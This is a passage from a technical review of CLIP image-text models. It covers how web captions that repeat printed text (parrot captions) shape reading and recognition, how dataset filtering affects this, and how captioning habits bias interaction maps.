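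Whether a model should rely on text is harder to judge when the text is a label on a container. People have to read the label on an opaque bottle to know whether it contains ketchup or mustard, and it would be odd to fault a model for doing the same. The label is evidence about the object, and if it were changed, it would be unclear whether the caption was still true. Relying on the label becomes a problem when the model follows it against better evidence, as with the apple and the sheet of paper with "iPad" written on it.

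X-rays often carry an "R" to show which side of the picture is the patient's right. A model can legitimately link that letter with "right" in a caption, but it shouldn't use the letter to decide whether the patient is ill. Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for skin lesions, where a word placed on the picture can't change the diagnosis. Misleading labels lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

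The same remedy would make a search engine worse at finding a particular street sign, because it impairs the reading of all text. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their altered models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Reading may well be worth that danger when a user's photographs show a parking ticket machine, book cover or shop sign. The danger is greater with the "dollar" patch, because the doll would be in the picture whatever word was printed there.

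## Audits and retraining on web captions

CLIP must have learned to match printed words with caption words during training, and web captions are a likely source. Online shops, for example, often describe a mug, poster or book by repeating what is printed on it. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues counted such captions in LAION-2B, the English part of a public dataset of web images. Their results are evidence about that one dataset and the CLIP models of that time.

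### Counting repeated words

Lin and colleagues ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes text in images, on 1.99 billion LAION-2B images and found text in 54.6% of them. They split each transcription and caption into words, and divided the number of distinct words in both by the number of distinct words in the caption. For a clock with "Be Mine" printed on it and the caption "Be Mine Wall Clock", the result is 50%. A caption with any result above zero is a parrot caption.

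On average, 15.4% of a caption's words matched the printed text exactly. Allowing small spelling differences, to make up for transcription errors, raised the share to 30.5%. The exact-match figure is too low where DeepSolo misread or missed words, mostly in images with more than 100 words (about 2% of the dataset). But it also overstates shared content, because words like "the" and "by" count as matches.

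The introduction to the 2023 preprint of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that over 90% of images with text have a caption that repeats at least one word printed in the image. The later conference version lowers this to over 60%, and its table lists 663.6 million such images, or 61% of the images with text. It describes these captions as "precisely" repeating a word, so the earlier figure may have included approximate matches. Even at the lower figure, a third of all LAION-2B captions repeat a printed word, compared with the estimate of about 4.4% for COCO. Part of this gap is due to common words, which the COCO estimate leaves out.

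A count of shared words doesn't show whether the picture also contains the thing the caption names. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand to find out:

| What in the image matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visual content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both visual content and text | 19.1% |
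| Text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In about 40% of the 500 pairs, the image contains text that matches the caption. In roughly half of these, the picture would match the caption even without the text, and many of the others are book covers. With 500 pairs, the larger shares could be off by about four percentage points.

### Erasing text from LAION images

To measure how much the printed text affects the CLIP score, Lin and colleagues erased it by inpainting. They made one copy of each image without any text and another without the words that also occur in the caption. To control for damage to the image, they also erased areas with the shape of another image's text. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave these average scores:

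| Image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No text in the original | 0.3223 |
| Original with text | 0.3358 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |
| Random areas erased, sized like all text | 0.3260 |
| Only words from the caption erased | 0.2993 |
| Random areas erased, sized like those words | 0.3341 |

Erasing all the text lowered the average score by 0.0384, of which random damage accounts for about 0.0098. The remaining drop of 0.0286 is small relative to a score of 0.3358, but CLIP multiplies scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. The drop therefore cuts the odds of the true caption by a factor of about 17 relative to any caption whose score stays the same.

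Erasing only the repeated words lowered the score by 0.0348 more than its random comparison did, a larger difference than for erasing all the text. Text that the caption doesn't repeat therefore seems to lower the score slightly, provided the averages cover the same images. Some individual images scored higher after the erasure, and Lin and colleagues give the example of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it. In the preprint they call visible text "the dominant factor" in these scores, but in the published version they call it "a dominant factor", which fits the results better.

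Captions were more likely to repeat large text in an image than small text. But image-caption pairs with larger repeated text did not usually have higher CLIP scores, and erasing small text sometimes changed the score a great deal.

### The filter at 0.28

These averages come from pairs that CLIP had already selected. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, from images in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and their alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages supply for screen readers and search engines. They scored every pair with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion images.

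An invented example shows how such a filter favours parrot captions. Two product photographs would each score 0.24 for their visual content alone. The filter rejects the one with no text. The other has the product's name printed on it, which raises its score to 0.31, so the filter keeps it. A dataset built this way has a higher share of images with printed names than the web pages it came from, and many of its images match their captions poorly without the text.

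The average effect of erasing text is probably larger in LAION-2B than it would be for unselected web images, since some pairs passed the 0.28 similarity filter only because of their text. The filter also makes it misleading to compare the average score of 0.2974 for erased images with the 0.3223 for images that never had text. Images without text had to score at least 0.28 as they were, while images with text only had to reach that score before erasure. The lower average therefore doesn't show that images with text generally have less relevant visual content.

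The filter also makes it harder to tell where CLIP learned to read text in images. OpenAI's model came first and helped select LAION-2B, so parrot captions in LAION-2B can't explain why that model reads. It learned from OpenAI's own training pairs, which are not public. The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B did learn from these captions, but the older model's response to text had already affected which pairs were kept.

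CC12M provides a partial comparison because its creators selected web images using fixed rules and no CLIP model. Lin and colleagues found text in 37.1% of its images and exact matches for 6.2% of its caption words, both well below the LAION-2B figures. Erasing all text lowered the average score from 0.3021 to 0.2912. Since this average includes images without text, the drop for images with text must be about 0.029, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B. The dependence on text is therefore weaker in CC12M but still substantial. However, the comparison has no control for random damage to the images, and the two datasets differ in more than the use of CLIP.

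### Scores for rendered words

To test reading without other image content, Lin and colleagues rendered each of the 400,000 most frequent caption words on a plain background in four colour combinations. They then measured the CLIP similarity between each image and the same word entered as text. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for the OpenCLIP version trained on LAION-2B, so they concluded that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text.

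The conclusion is plausible, but training doesn't constrain the overall level of a model's scores, so a model could have a higher average without reading any better. Also scoring each picture against wrong words would remove this doubt. Models trained on LAION-2B made fewer errors than OpenAI's on the sticky-note photographs, so reading well doesn't mean favoring printed words over objects.

The test also included two models trained on unfiltered data from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for ways to select web pairs. The model trained on a pool of 128 million pairs averaged 0.268, and the one trained on a pool of 1.28 billion averaged 0.338. If the averages are at least roughly comparable, a model can learn to match printed words without filtering by CLIP score. The filter would then strengthen an effect that ordinary web captions already produce.

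### Retraining on selected captions

An audit can show that a dataset contains many parrot captions and that models trained on it respond to text in images. But the two facts could have separate causes, or the model could have shaped the dataset, as OpenAI's CLIP shaped LAION. In a retraining experiment, researchers choose the data first, train new models from scratch and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If the models differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of data caused the difference.

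Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B on several subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million pairs. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%, was:

| Training pairs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| Images without text | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Images with text | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Images with text, no word shared with the caption | 19.3% | 13.2% |
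| At least 30% of caption words printed in the image | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| All caption words printed in the image | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The images in the fourth row all contain text, yet models trained on them did about as well as models trained on a random selection. Text in images therefore does little harm to recognition unless the captions repeat it. With 12 million pairs, accuracy was higher overall but the pattern was the same.

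Lin and colleagues also selected pairs by how much their CLIP score changed when all the text was erased from the images. Pairs whose score rose had an average original score of 0.319, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 18.1% on ImageNet. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 0.9%. The group with the highest average score was therefore by far the worst for learning to recognise objects. Its high average is partly a result of the selection, since a score can only fall that far if it starts high.

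The models' ability to read text changed in the opposite direction. In Lin and colleagues' smaller CC12M experiment, again with 3 million pairs and a ResNet-50, the average score for rendered words was 0.121 after training on images without text, 0.186 after training on a random selection and 0.220 after training only on images with text. The order was the same for LAION-2B. Further raising the share of caption words that also appear in the image did not improve reading, perhaps because captions that consist mostly of printed words tend to be short.

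Training on images containing text, rather than on a random selection, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 20.5% to 16.1% in CC12M and from 20.4% to 7.1% in LAION-2B. The larger drop in LAION-2B would be expected if LAION's filter had admitted many images for their text alone, but the experiment doesn't isolate the filter from the other differences between the datasets.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, a related model that can also write captions and answer questions, to see which tasks benefit from reading text in images. On TextCaps, whose captions refer to such text, BLIP ranked the right image first in 70.1% of searches after training on images with text, 56.3% after training on a random selection and 31.8% after training on images without text. On COCO, the corresponding figures were 42.9%, 48.9% and 50.0%.

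### What the retraining isolates

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of captions affects both reading and recognition, but weaker evidence that the repeated words themselves are responsible, because the subsets also differ in other ways. Images whose captions consist entirely of words printed in the image are often covers, posters and slides, and few show the animals and vehicles in ImageNet. A model trained on them would recognise dogs badly even if it had learned nothing about letters.

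Maini and colleagues controlled for this by making the pairs themselves. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and added more pairs of one kind at a time, without increasing the number of training steps. The added pairs changed accuracy on ten ImageNet categories as follows, in the paper's units of change per million pairs:

| Kind of pair added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching picture | +0.23 |
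| Matching picture with a random caption printed on it | +0.24 |
| Matching picture with its own caption printed on it | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture | −0.80 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption printed on it | −0.89 |

Recognition depended on whether the picture showed the thing in the caption, and printing the caption on the picture made little difference in either case. The poor recognition after training on LAION's parrot captions is therefore probably due mainly to pictures that don't show the objects their captions name. Maini and colleagues did not test reading, so their experiment doesn't show how much a model learns about letters from captions that repeat the text in a picture.

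Other work suggests that a model can learn useful features of printed text without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes image encoders trained only on web images and then connected to a language model to answer questions. On questions about documents, charts and other text, the encoders averaged 26.8 when trained on all the images, 33.2 when trained on the half that contained text, and 40.4 when trained on the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on all the images with their captions, averaged 36.1.

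Lin and colleagues believe that parrot captions give CLIP its ability to read. The results for encoders trained without captions suggest a narrower claim. The image encoder can learn to represent letters from images alone, but it needs paired text, which parrot captions provide, to place its embedding of a printed word near the text encoder's embedding of the same word.

### Filtering by visual content

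T-MARS, the method of Maini and colleagues, uses the erasure test to select training data. A program finds the text in each image and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP scores the edited image against the original caption, and the method discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. Training then uses the original images from the remaining pairs, including their text. The program doesn't need to transcribe the text, and finding it takes about a tenth as much computation as transcribing it.

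Among 500 pairs sorted by hand, the method removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. Of the 96 pairs in which both the text and the visual content matched, it kept 46, while a filter that removes every image whose text repeats the caption kept 21. The method also wrongly removed 76 of the 234 pairs with matching visual content and no text.

Maini and colleagues compared the filters by training models with the same amount of computation. The first column below starts from 64 million LAION pairs and the second from DataComp's unfiltered pool of 128 million:

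| Filter | ImageNet accuracy, LAION (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet accuracy, DataComp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| No repeated text | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 25.8% | 33.0% |

Filtering by CLIP score raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points on the unfiltered pool, presumably because it removed many mismatched pairs. LAION had already been through such a filter, and a second, stricter one slightly lowered accuracy. T-MARS did best on both, which suggests that a CLIP score is a useful filter if printed text can't raise it.

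### Newer datasets and encoders

CLIP scores are still a common way to select image-text pairs. *ReSpec* (2025) describes requiring a minimum score as common practice, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports removing mismatched pairs with a Chinese version of CLIP and with SigLIP 2. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a minimum score of 0.20 with a multilingual CLIP model and also removes images that probably have watermarks. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) instead trains a model to select the data for CLIP.

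Recaptioning replaces the alt-text with a description written by a model, which could break the link between captions and text printed in the image. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents new captions for part of Re-LAION-5B, the version of LAION-5B that LAION released after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse images. That revision was about safety, so there is little reason to expect fewer parrot captions in the remaining alt-texts. A captioning model that can read may also quote the text in the image, so recaptioned data needs a separate count of parrot captions.

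Developers of image generators often want their models to learn to draw legible text, such as signs, and captions that repeat the text in an image are useful training examples for this. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes recaptioning the training data on a large scale and adding posters, logos and synthetic images with clean printed text.

SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, still learns mainly from web alt-texts. Tschannen and colleagues used WebLI, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, and added a filter that targets biases in sensitive attributes rather than repeated text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) keeps the training data unchanged and suppresses the parts of CLIP that carry written words while the model is in use. The LAION-2B percentages may not hold for these datasets or models.

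### Dataset evidence and a single map

A count of parrot captions can't establish much about a single link, such as the one between "doll" and "dollar". If the map explains one of OpenAI's models, nobody outside the company can count the parrot captions in its training data. For a model trained on LAION-2B, such a count exists, but it doesn't give the probability that this link comes from reading, because that depends on how the model processes one image and its caption. A count of exact word matches would also leave out this pair, since "doll" and "dollar" are different words.

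Web training teaches CLIP to match printed words, so if a caption word is strongly linked to the same word on a book cover, a good first guess is that CLIP is matching the printed text. That guess is weaker for a COCO photograph of a dog in a field, which usually contains no text. A researcher with many maps to check could start with product photographs, posters and covers, where a link that looks well grounded is most likely to depend on text.

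Lin and colleagues released a retrained model that allows a more direct test. They trained it on 107 million LAION-2B pairs after removing every image with detected text. Its average score for rendered words was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model, and its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's. If this model's map no longer linked "doll" to the letters but still linked it to the doll itself, that would support the idea that the original link to the letters came from training on images with text. But Lin and colleagues also selected the pairs for high CLIP scores and attractive images, so the two models differ in more than their exposure to text. Erasing the letters from the photograph is a simpler test, and it can be done with the model that produced the original map.

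## Effects of a dataset's caption habits

Besides repeating printed words, people who write web captions choose which things to mention, which to mention first and what to call them. CLIP can learn these habits along with the names of things, and an interaction map may reflect both.

### One architecture, six training sets

Moeller and colleagues computed exCLIP maps for six ViT-B/16 models with different training data. The models were OpenAI's, MetaCLIP, and four trained on LAION, CommonPool, DataComp and DFN. A filtering network selected the DFN data, while MetaCLIP's developers balanced theirs by metadata. MetaCLIP also uses a slightly different activation function. Moeller and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on captioned images from COCO or Flickr30k and tested it on other images from the same collection. They fine-tuned for five passes through the data in batches of 64 image-caption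 pairs, using CLIP's usual contrastive loss without bounding boxes.

The table gives the median pointing-game energy (the share of positive values inside the object's box) and the pointing-game accuracy in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training data | COCO, energy | COCO, accuracy | Flickr30k, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 → 78.0 | 79.0 → 82.9 | 64.4 → 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 → 71.1 | 63.3 → 83.2 | 38.2 → 54.6 |
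| DFN | 46.5 → 71.4 | 54.3 → 74.6 | 35.4 → 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 → 57.5 | 52.3 → 77.1 | 37.0 → 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 → 57.7 | 58.8 → 67.1 | 36.7 → 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 → 72.4 | 56.0 → 75.1 | 32.8 → 50.7 |

Architecture doesn't explain OpenAI's lead, since its ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 models, with energies of 66.3 and 63.5 on COCO, also scored above the five other unmodified models. Balancing the data is probably not the whole reason either, because MetaCLIP, which was trained on balanced data, scored about the same as the rest. OpenAI's data are not public, and the models may differ in how long they trained, so the table can't show which property of the captions matters. A high energy also doesn't mean that a model relies less on writing in the image. On Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs with sticky notes, OpenAI's models predicted the written word far more often than models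 trained on LAION-2B did.

Energy may also exaggerate the differences. The unmodified DataComp model scores 38.5, not far above chance, which is probably near 28. Yet its highest value falls inside the box for 56.0% of objects, compared with 35% to 39% for InteractionLIME, whose image maps are close to random. The DataComp model's strongest link is often in the right place, but weaker positive values are spread over the rest of the image.

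The published figures are not fully consistent. The fine-tuned LAION model's energy on Flickr30k appears as 54.3, 54.6 and 56.3 in different tables. For the fine-tuned DFN model on COCO, Moeller and colleagues report a median of 71.4 but also say that 53.3% of the pairs scored above 80, which would put the median above 80. These figures would be compatible if 71.4 were a mean. The direction of the change is still clear, because accuracy also rose and the improvements were statistically significant for every model.

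### Sheep, snowboards and clocks

Moeller and colleagues also broke down the LAION model's COCO results by class. Before fine-tuning, average energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards, with bears and elephants near the top and cell phones and baseball bats near the bottom. Most classes improved with fine-tuning. Horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks improved the most relative to the variation within each class. In one photograph, the unmodified model failed to link "clock" with the clock, and in another it gave the surfboard a negative link with its name. The fine-tuned model linked both correctly.

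The ranking of classes partly reflects object size. If a sheep's box covered 60% of the image, an energy of 0.92 would be about 1.5 times chance, while an energy of 0.07 for a snowboard whose box covered 2% would be 3.5 times chance. Snowboards and baseball bats also appear in the kind of predictable scenes that produced about half of exCLIP's failures. The improvement within a class is better evidence about the model, because the boxes are the same before and after.

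### What fine-tuning may have taught

Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models generalised poorly beyond their training domain and "seem to require explicit exposure to some object classes". A complete lack of exposure is unlikely for something as common as a clock, and one of the LAION captions in the audit by Lin and colleagues describes a wall clock. A more plausible explanation is that web data show many clocks on their own as products and fewer among other objects in a street or a kitchen.

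Alternatively, the models may have already recognised the objects and learned COCO's way of describing them. COCO's captions are sentences people wrote to describe a picture, whereas alt-texts are often titles or product names. Web pages may also call an object "iPhone" or "smartphone" where COCO has "cell phone". This is an inference, but it is easy to test by changing the noun in the caption and recomputing the map.

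Fine-tuning may instead have made the models easier for exCLIP to explain. exCLIP takes its values from the second-to-last layer, so energy rises if the encoder keeps more of its information about an object at that object's position. Energy also depends on the map's zero point. Suppose 20 patches inside the box have a value of 3 and 80 outside have a value of 1, which gives an energy of 43%. Subtracting 0.5 from every value raises energy to 56%, and subtracting 1 raises it to 100%, although the differences between patches stay the same.

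A uniform shift like this leaves the highest value in the same position, so it can't explain why accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points for the LAION and DataComp models. Information moving between positions could explain it. Deletion tests on the unmodified LAION model would help here, but Moeller and colleagues ran them only on the fine-tuned LAION model and the unmodified OpenAI model. exCLIP's image deletion area was 22% below that of a random order on the fine-tuned LAION model and 20% below on the OpenAI model. If the figure were similar for the unmodified LAION model, exCLIP would probably have explained that model about as well before fine-tuning as after.

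The three explanations predict different results in some further comparisons:

| Comparison | If fine-tuning improved recognition | If it taught COCO's wording | If it only made the maps easier to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the COCO-tuned model on Flickr30k and HNC | Gains for the kinds of object that COCO contains | Gains on Flickr30k, but few on HNC's template captions | Gains on both, for all kinds of object |
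| Leave every pair with a clock out of the fine-tuning | "Clock" improves little | "Clock" improves in sentences like COCO's | "Clock" improves as much as before |
| Fine-tune on COCO images with captions reworded as alt-texts | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Paint out the object and measure the fall in the score | The score falls more than before fine-tuning | It falls more only with captions like COCO's | It falls about as much as before |

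The last comparison should also include painting out an equal area elsewhere, because fine-tuning can change the scale of the scores. Testing on a different dataset needs no new training, but Moeller and colleagues report results for each fine-tuned model only on the dataset it was tuned on. They also don't report results for the other attribution methods on the same model before and after fine-tuning. FIxLIP would be especially useful for this before-and-after comparison because its maps don't depend on where the encoder stores its information.

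One result suggests that fine-tuning concentrated weight on the right object more than it separated objects from each other. The share of cases in which a word had a negative total with a different object's box rose only from 65.6% to 70.1%. On the evidence so far, fine-tuning probably changed the models themselves, but better recognition and familiar wording are equally possible explanations.

### Objects that captions mention first

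The order in which a caption names objects also affects its embedding. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) tested this without images. It compared the embeddings of captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" with those of captions naming a single object, to find which object was the closest match. If order made no difference, the first object in a four-object caption would be the closest match 25% of the time. The actual rate was 48.2% in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 64.0% in the LAION version and 71.1% in the DataComp version.

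This is the reverse of the three datasets' order in the energy scores, but three models are too few to establish that a strong preference for the first object weakens grounding. The pattern also did not hold for captions about simple shapes, where the first object won 66.9%, 67.8% and 62.2% of the time, and the two comparisons used vision transformers of different sizes.

The one-way attention in CLIP's text encoder does not seem to explain the preference for the first object, because a CLIP model whose text encoder attends in both directions also favoured it, at 44.0%. Two encoders trained only on text, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, slightly favoured the last object. Abbasi and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference comes from training with images.

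One proposed explanation is that the text encoder's bias toward the first object in a caption begins in the image encoder, which favours large objects. In computer-generated scenes with one large object and three small ones, the image embedding was closest to that of a picture of the large object in about two-thirds of cases for OpenAI's model and over 85% for the LAION and DataComp models. If captions usually name the largest object first, a text encoder that gives more weight to the first object will agree better with this image encoder.

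Abbasi and colleagues sampled 200,000 LAION pairs, extracted the objects from each caption with a language model and measured each object's area in the image with a segmentation program. The largest object usually came early in the caption. They also tested a LAION model at five points in its training, between 2 and 10 billion examples, and found that its preference for the first object mentioned grew. Both results are consistent with the idea that word order in the captions caused the preference, but neither shows that it did. Showing this would require training a second model on the same pairs with the order of the objects in each caption randomised.

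A mathematical argument explains why such a preference might persist through training. Suppose a caption contains d independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and both encoders ignore the same k of them. A matching pair still has a cosine of 1, and the cosine of an unrelated pair still approaches 0 as d grows. The contrastive loss therefore approaches the same value as with complete embeddings. Real captions mention only a few things, which are often related, so the proof shows only that encoders can omit content with little effect on the loss. It doesn't explain why they would neglect later objects in particular.

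An invented example shows how the two preferences could appear in an interaction map. The image contains a large dog and a small ball, and the values are in hundredths of the CLIP score:

| Caption | Link of "dog" with the dog | Link of "ball" with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog and a ball" | 10 | 4 |
| "a ball and a dog" | 8 | 7 |

Being named first adds 2 to the dog's link and 3 to the ball's. Averaged over both captions, the dog's link is still larger, at 9 against the ball's 5.5, which is consistent with a preference for large objects. A researcher who saw only the first caption's map could easily conclude that the model had trouble recognising the ball. The pointing game would not reveal the preference for large objects or the one for first-named objects, because it scores one word at a time and all the positive values are in the right boxes.

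These preferences can outweigh a factual error. Abbasi and colleagues had GPT-4o reword COCO captions so that the true caption named the largest object last, while the false caption named it first and replaced something else at the end with an absent object. For example, a true caption ended with "dog", while the false one began with the dog and changed the car window to a mirror. OpenAI's model scored the true caption higher in only 26.4% of cases, compared with 63.5% when the true caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions, got 28.7% and 72.0% on the same two tests, so further training on COCO doesn't remove the problem.

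In their test with hard negative captions, Moeller and colleagues replaced a noun and kept the word order the same, so the drop they found in the score is evidence about recognition, not sensitivity to order. For longer texts, the effect of changing the order may depend on the model and the test. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* reports that swapping the first two sentences of the descriptions in Urban1k hardly changed retrieval with OpenAI's CLIP, possibly because its performance was already low.

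Object size affects the score even when a caption names only one thing. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) paired 24,610 COCO images, each with one large and one small object, with captions like "There is a pizza" and "There is a knife". The average CLIPScore, a rescaled CLIP similarity score, was 0.434 for captions naming the large object and 0.396 for those naming the small one. Shuffling the words barely changed either figure. Small objects are also harder to recognise, so the gap does not come entirely from habits learned from captions.

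### Lemons, eggplants and motorcycles

Some words are so closely associated that one can stand in for the other. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked CLIP which of five colours completed a sentence about one of them. With a single object, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it chose the right colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. For example, when a lemon was next to an eggplant, CLIP scored "purple" highest for the lemon.

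If CLIP were merely confusing the two objects, it should choose the two colours about equally often, but it strongly prefers the wrong one. Yamada and colleagues suggest that this is because the word "lemon" already accounts for both the fruit and its usual yellow, so adding "yellow" gains little, while "purple" accounts for the eggplant, which isn't in the sentence. If so, the preference should disappear when the colours are unusual, because "lemon" doesn't account for a red lemon's colour. With generated pictures of unnaturally coloured produce, CLIP chose the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%.

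Yamada and colleagues also found the bias for parts of things, such as a plant's leaves or a car's wheels. They inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions about ordinary photographs and attributed about half to the bias. Models trained with a contrastive loss showed it most strongly. OFA, which learned only by predicting text, chose the right colour in 85.5% of cases.

An interaction map of the false caption would probably look well grounded. "Lemon" would have a strong link with the lemon and "purple" with the eggplant, so each word would be linked to something it correctly describes, even though the caption is wrong. For the true caption, the map might show a weaker link between "yellow" and the lemon, because "lemon" already accounts for much of the match. In FIxLIP, this redundancy should also produce a negative interaction between "yellow" and "lemon". These are predictions,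 since Yamada and colleagues did not compute interaction maps.

If the eggplant were repainted green, any remaining link with "purple" would come from recognising an eggplant, not from seeing its colour. A copy of the image with a green ball in place of the eggplant would control for other effects of the colour.

Caption habits can also lead CLIP to associate one object with another. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows a heatmap in which CLIP's response to "motorcycle" includes the rider, while its response to "person" barely picks out the rider. The paper attributes this partly to the separate encoders and partly to training on web captions, which favors representing the most conspicuous object together with its surroundings. Someone captioning a photo of a motorcycle may well not mention the person on it. An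 interaction map would then show links between "motorcycle" and the patches containing the rider, but only weak links between "person" and those patches.

To connect such a link with captions, researchers need to know how often the two words occur together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this in the captions of LAION-400M with pointwise mutual information:

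PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / ( p(c₁) p(c₂) ) ]

Here p(c₁, c₂) is the share of captions that contain both words, and p(c₁) and p(c₂) are the shares that contain each one. If "racket" and "court" each occurred in 1% of captions and together in 0.5%, they would appear together 50 times as often as expected by chance. The paper compares CLIP's accuracy on inputs with the highest and lowest values. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) instead counts how often objects appear together in training pairs and relates this to retrieval with new combinations of them.

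The same counts could be compared with interaction maps. If caption habits cause misplaced links, the link between "racket" and the court should be stronger in models whose training data pair the two more often. But caption counts alone would miss some associations. People seldom write "yellow lemon", because the colour is obvious, so the words may rarely occur together even though nearly every lemon pictured is yellow.

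Fine-tuning can strengthen associations of this kind. Yamada and colleagues added a transformer that combines CLIP's image and text outputs and trained it to answer questions about photographs. With the CLIP encoders frozen, accuracy at choosing the colour of produce rose from 1.1% to 35.2% for natural colours but fell from 43.6% to 21.6% for unnatural ones, where the model mostly chose colours that were not in the picture. They conclude that it had learned which colours usually go with which objects. Only a version with additional pretraining on 9.18 million image-text pairs did better than the original CLIP on unnatural colours, at 57.4%.

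Their fine-tuning shows that better results on ordinary photographs can come from learning what is typical. It used a different architecture and loss from Moeller and colleagues', so it is not evidence of what happened in the COCO-tuned models. Testing those models on objects in unusual places or colours would show whether their higher energy depends on typical scenes.

### The style of a captioning model

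Captions that models write to replace alt-texts have their own stylistic patterns. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images using three prompts. A text classifier identified with over 99% accuracy which model had written a caption. Gemini often described the camera angle and used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. Claude often commented on the lighting.

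The classifier was still right in more than 95% of cases after another model had paraphrased the captions, and in 92.9% when it received only keywords. It therefore relied largely on which things a captioning model mentioned, more than on how it phrased them.

CLIP's text embeddings preserve differences in caption style. A linear classifier given only a caption's embedding identified its author 94.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. But this information helped little in matching captions to images. Tao and colleagues gave each caption to an image generator, then trained small projections on top of CLIP's embeddings to identify which of the three captions had produced a given image. Accuracy was only 53.0%, which they attribute mainly to image generators failing to reproduce details such as viewpoint and exact shades of colour. The result therefore doesn't measure how much style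 affects CLIP scores for real photographs.

Much of any effect of caption style may not appear in an interaction map. A phrase like "the image depicts" could raise or lower the score with almost any picture. FIxLIP would put this effect in the single terms for those words, and exCLIP would leave it out. A phrase like "slightly low angle" describes the whole picture, so its links might correctly be weak and spread over many patches.

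Caption style could also change the links of other words. In a caption that lists ten details, "dog" is one of many contributions to the embedding, while in a short caption it may dominate. To measure this, a researcher could insert the same noun into captions from all three models, keep its position similar, and compare its links with the same object. Much of the material for this test is available, because the captions by Tao and colleagues describe some of the same kinds of COCO image that Moeller and colleagues used. If the links of "dog" vary more between captioning styles than between repeated runs, the surrounding sentence accounts for part of what the map shows for that word.
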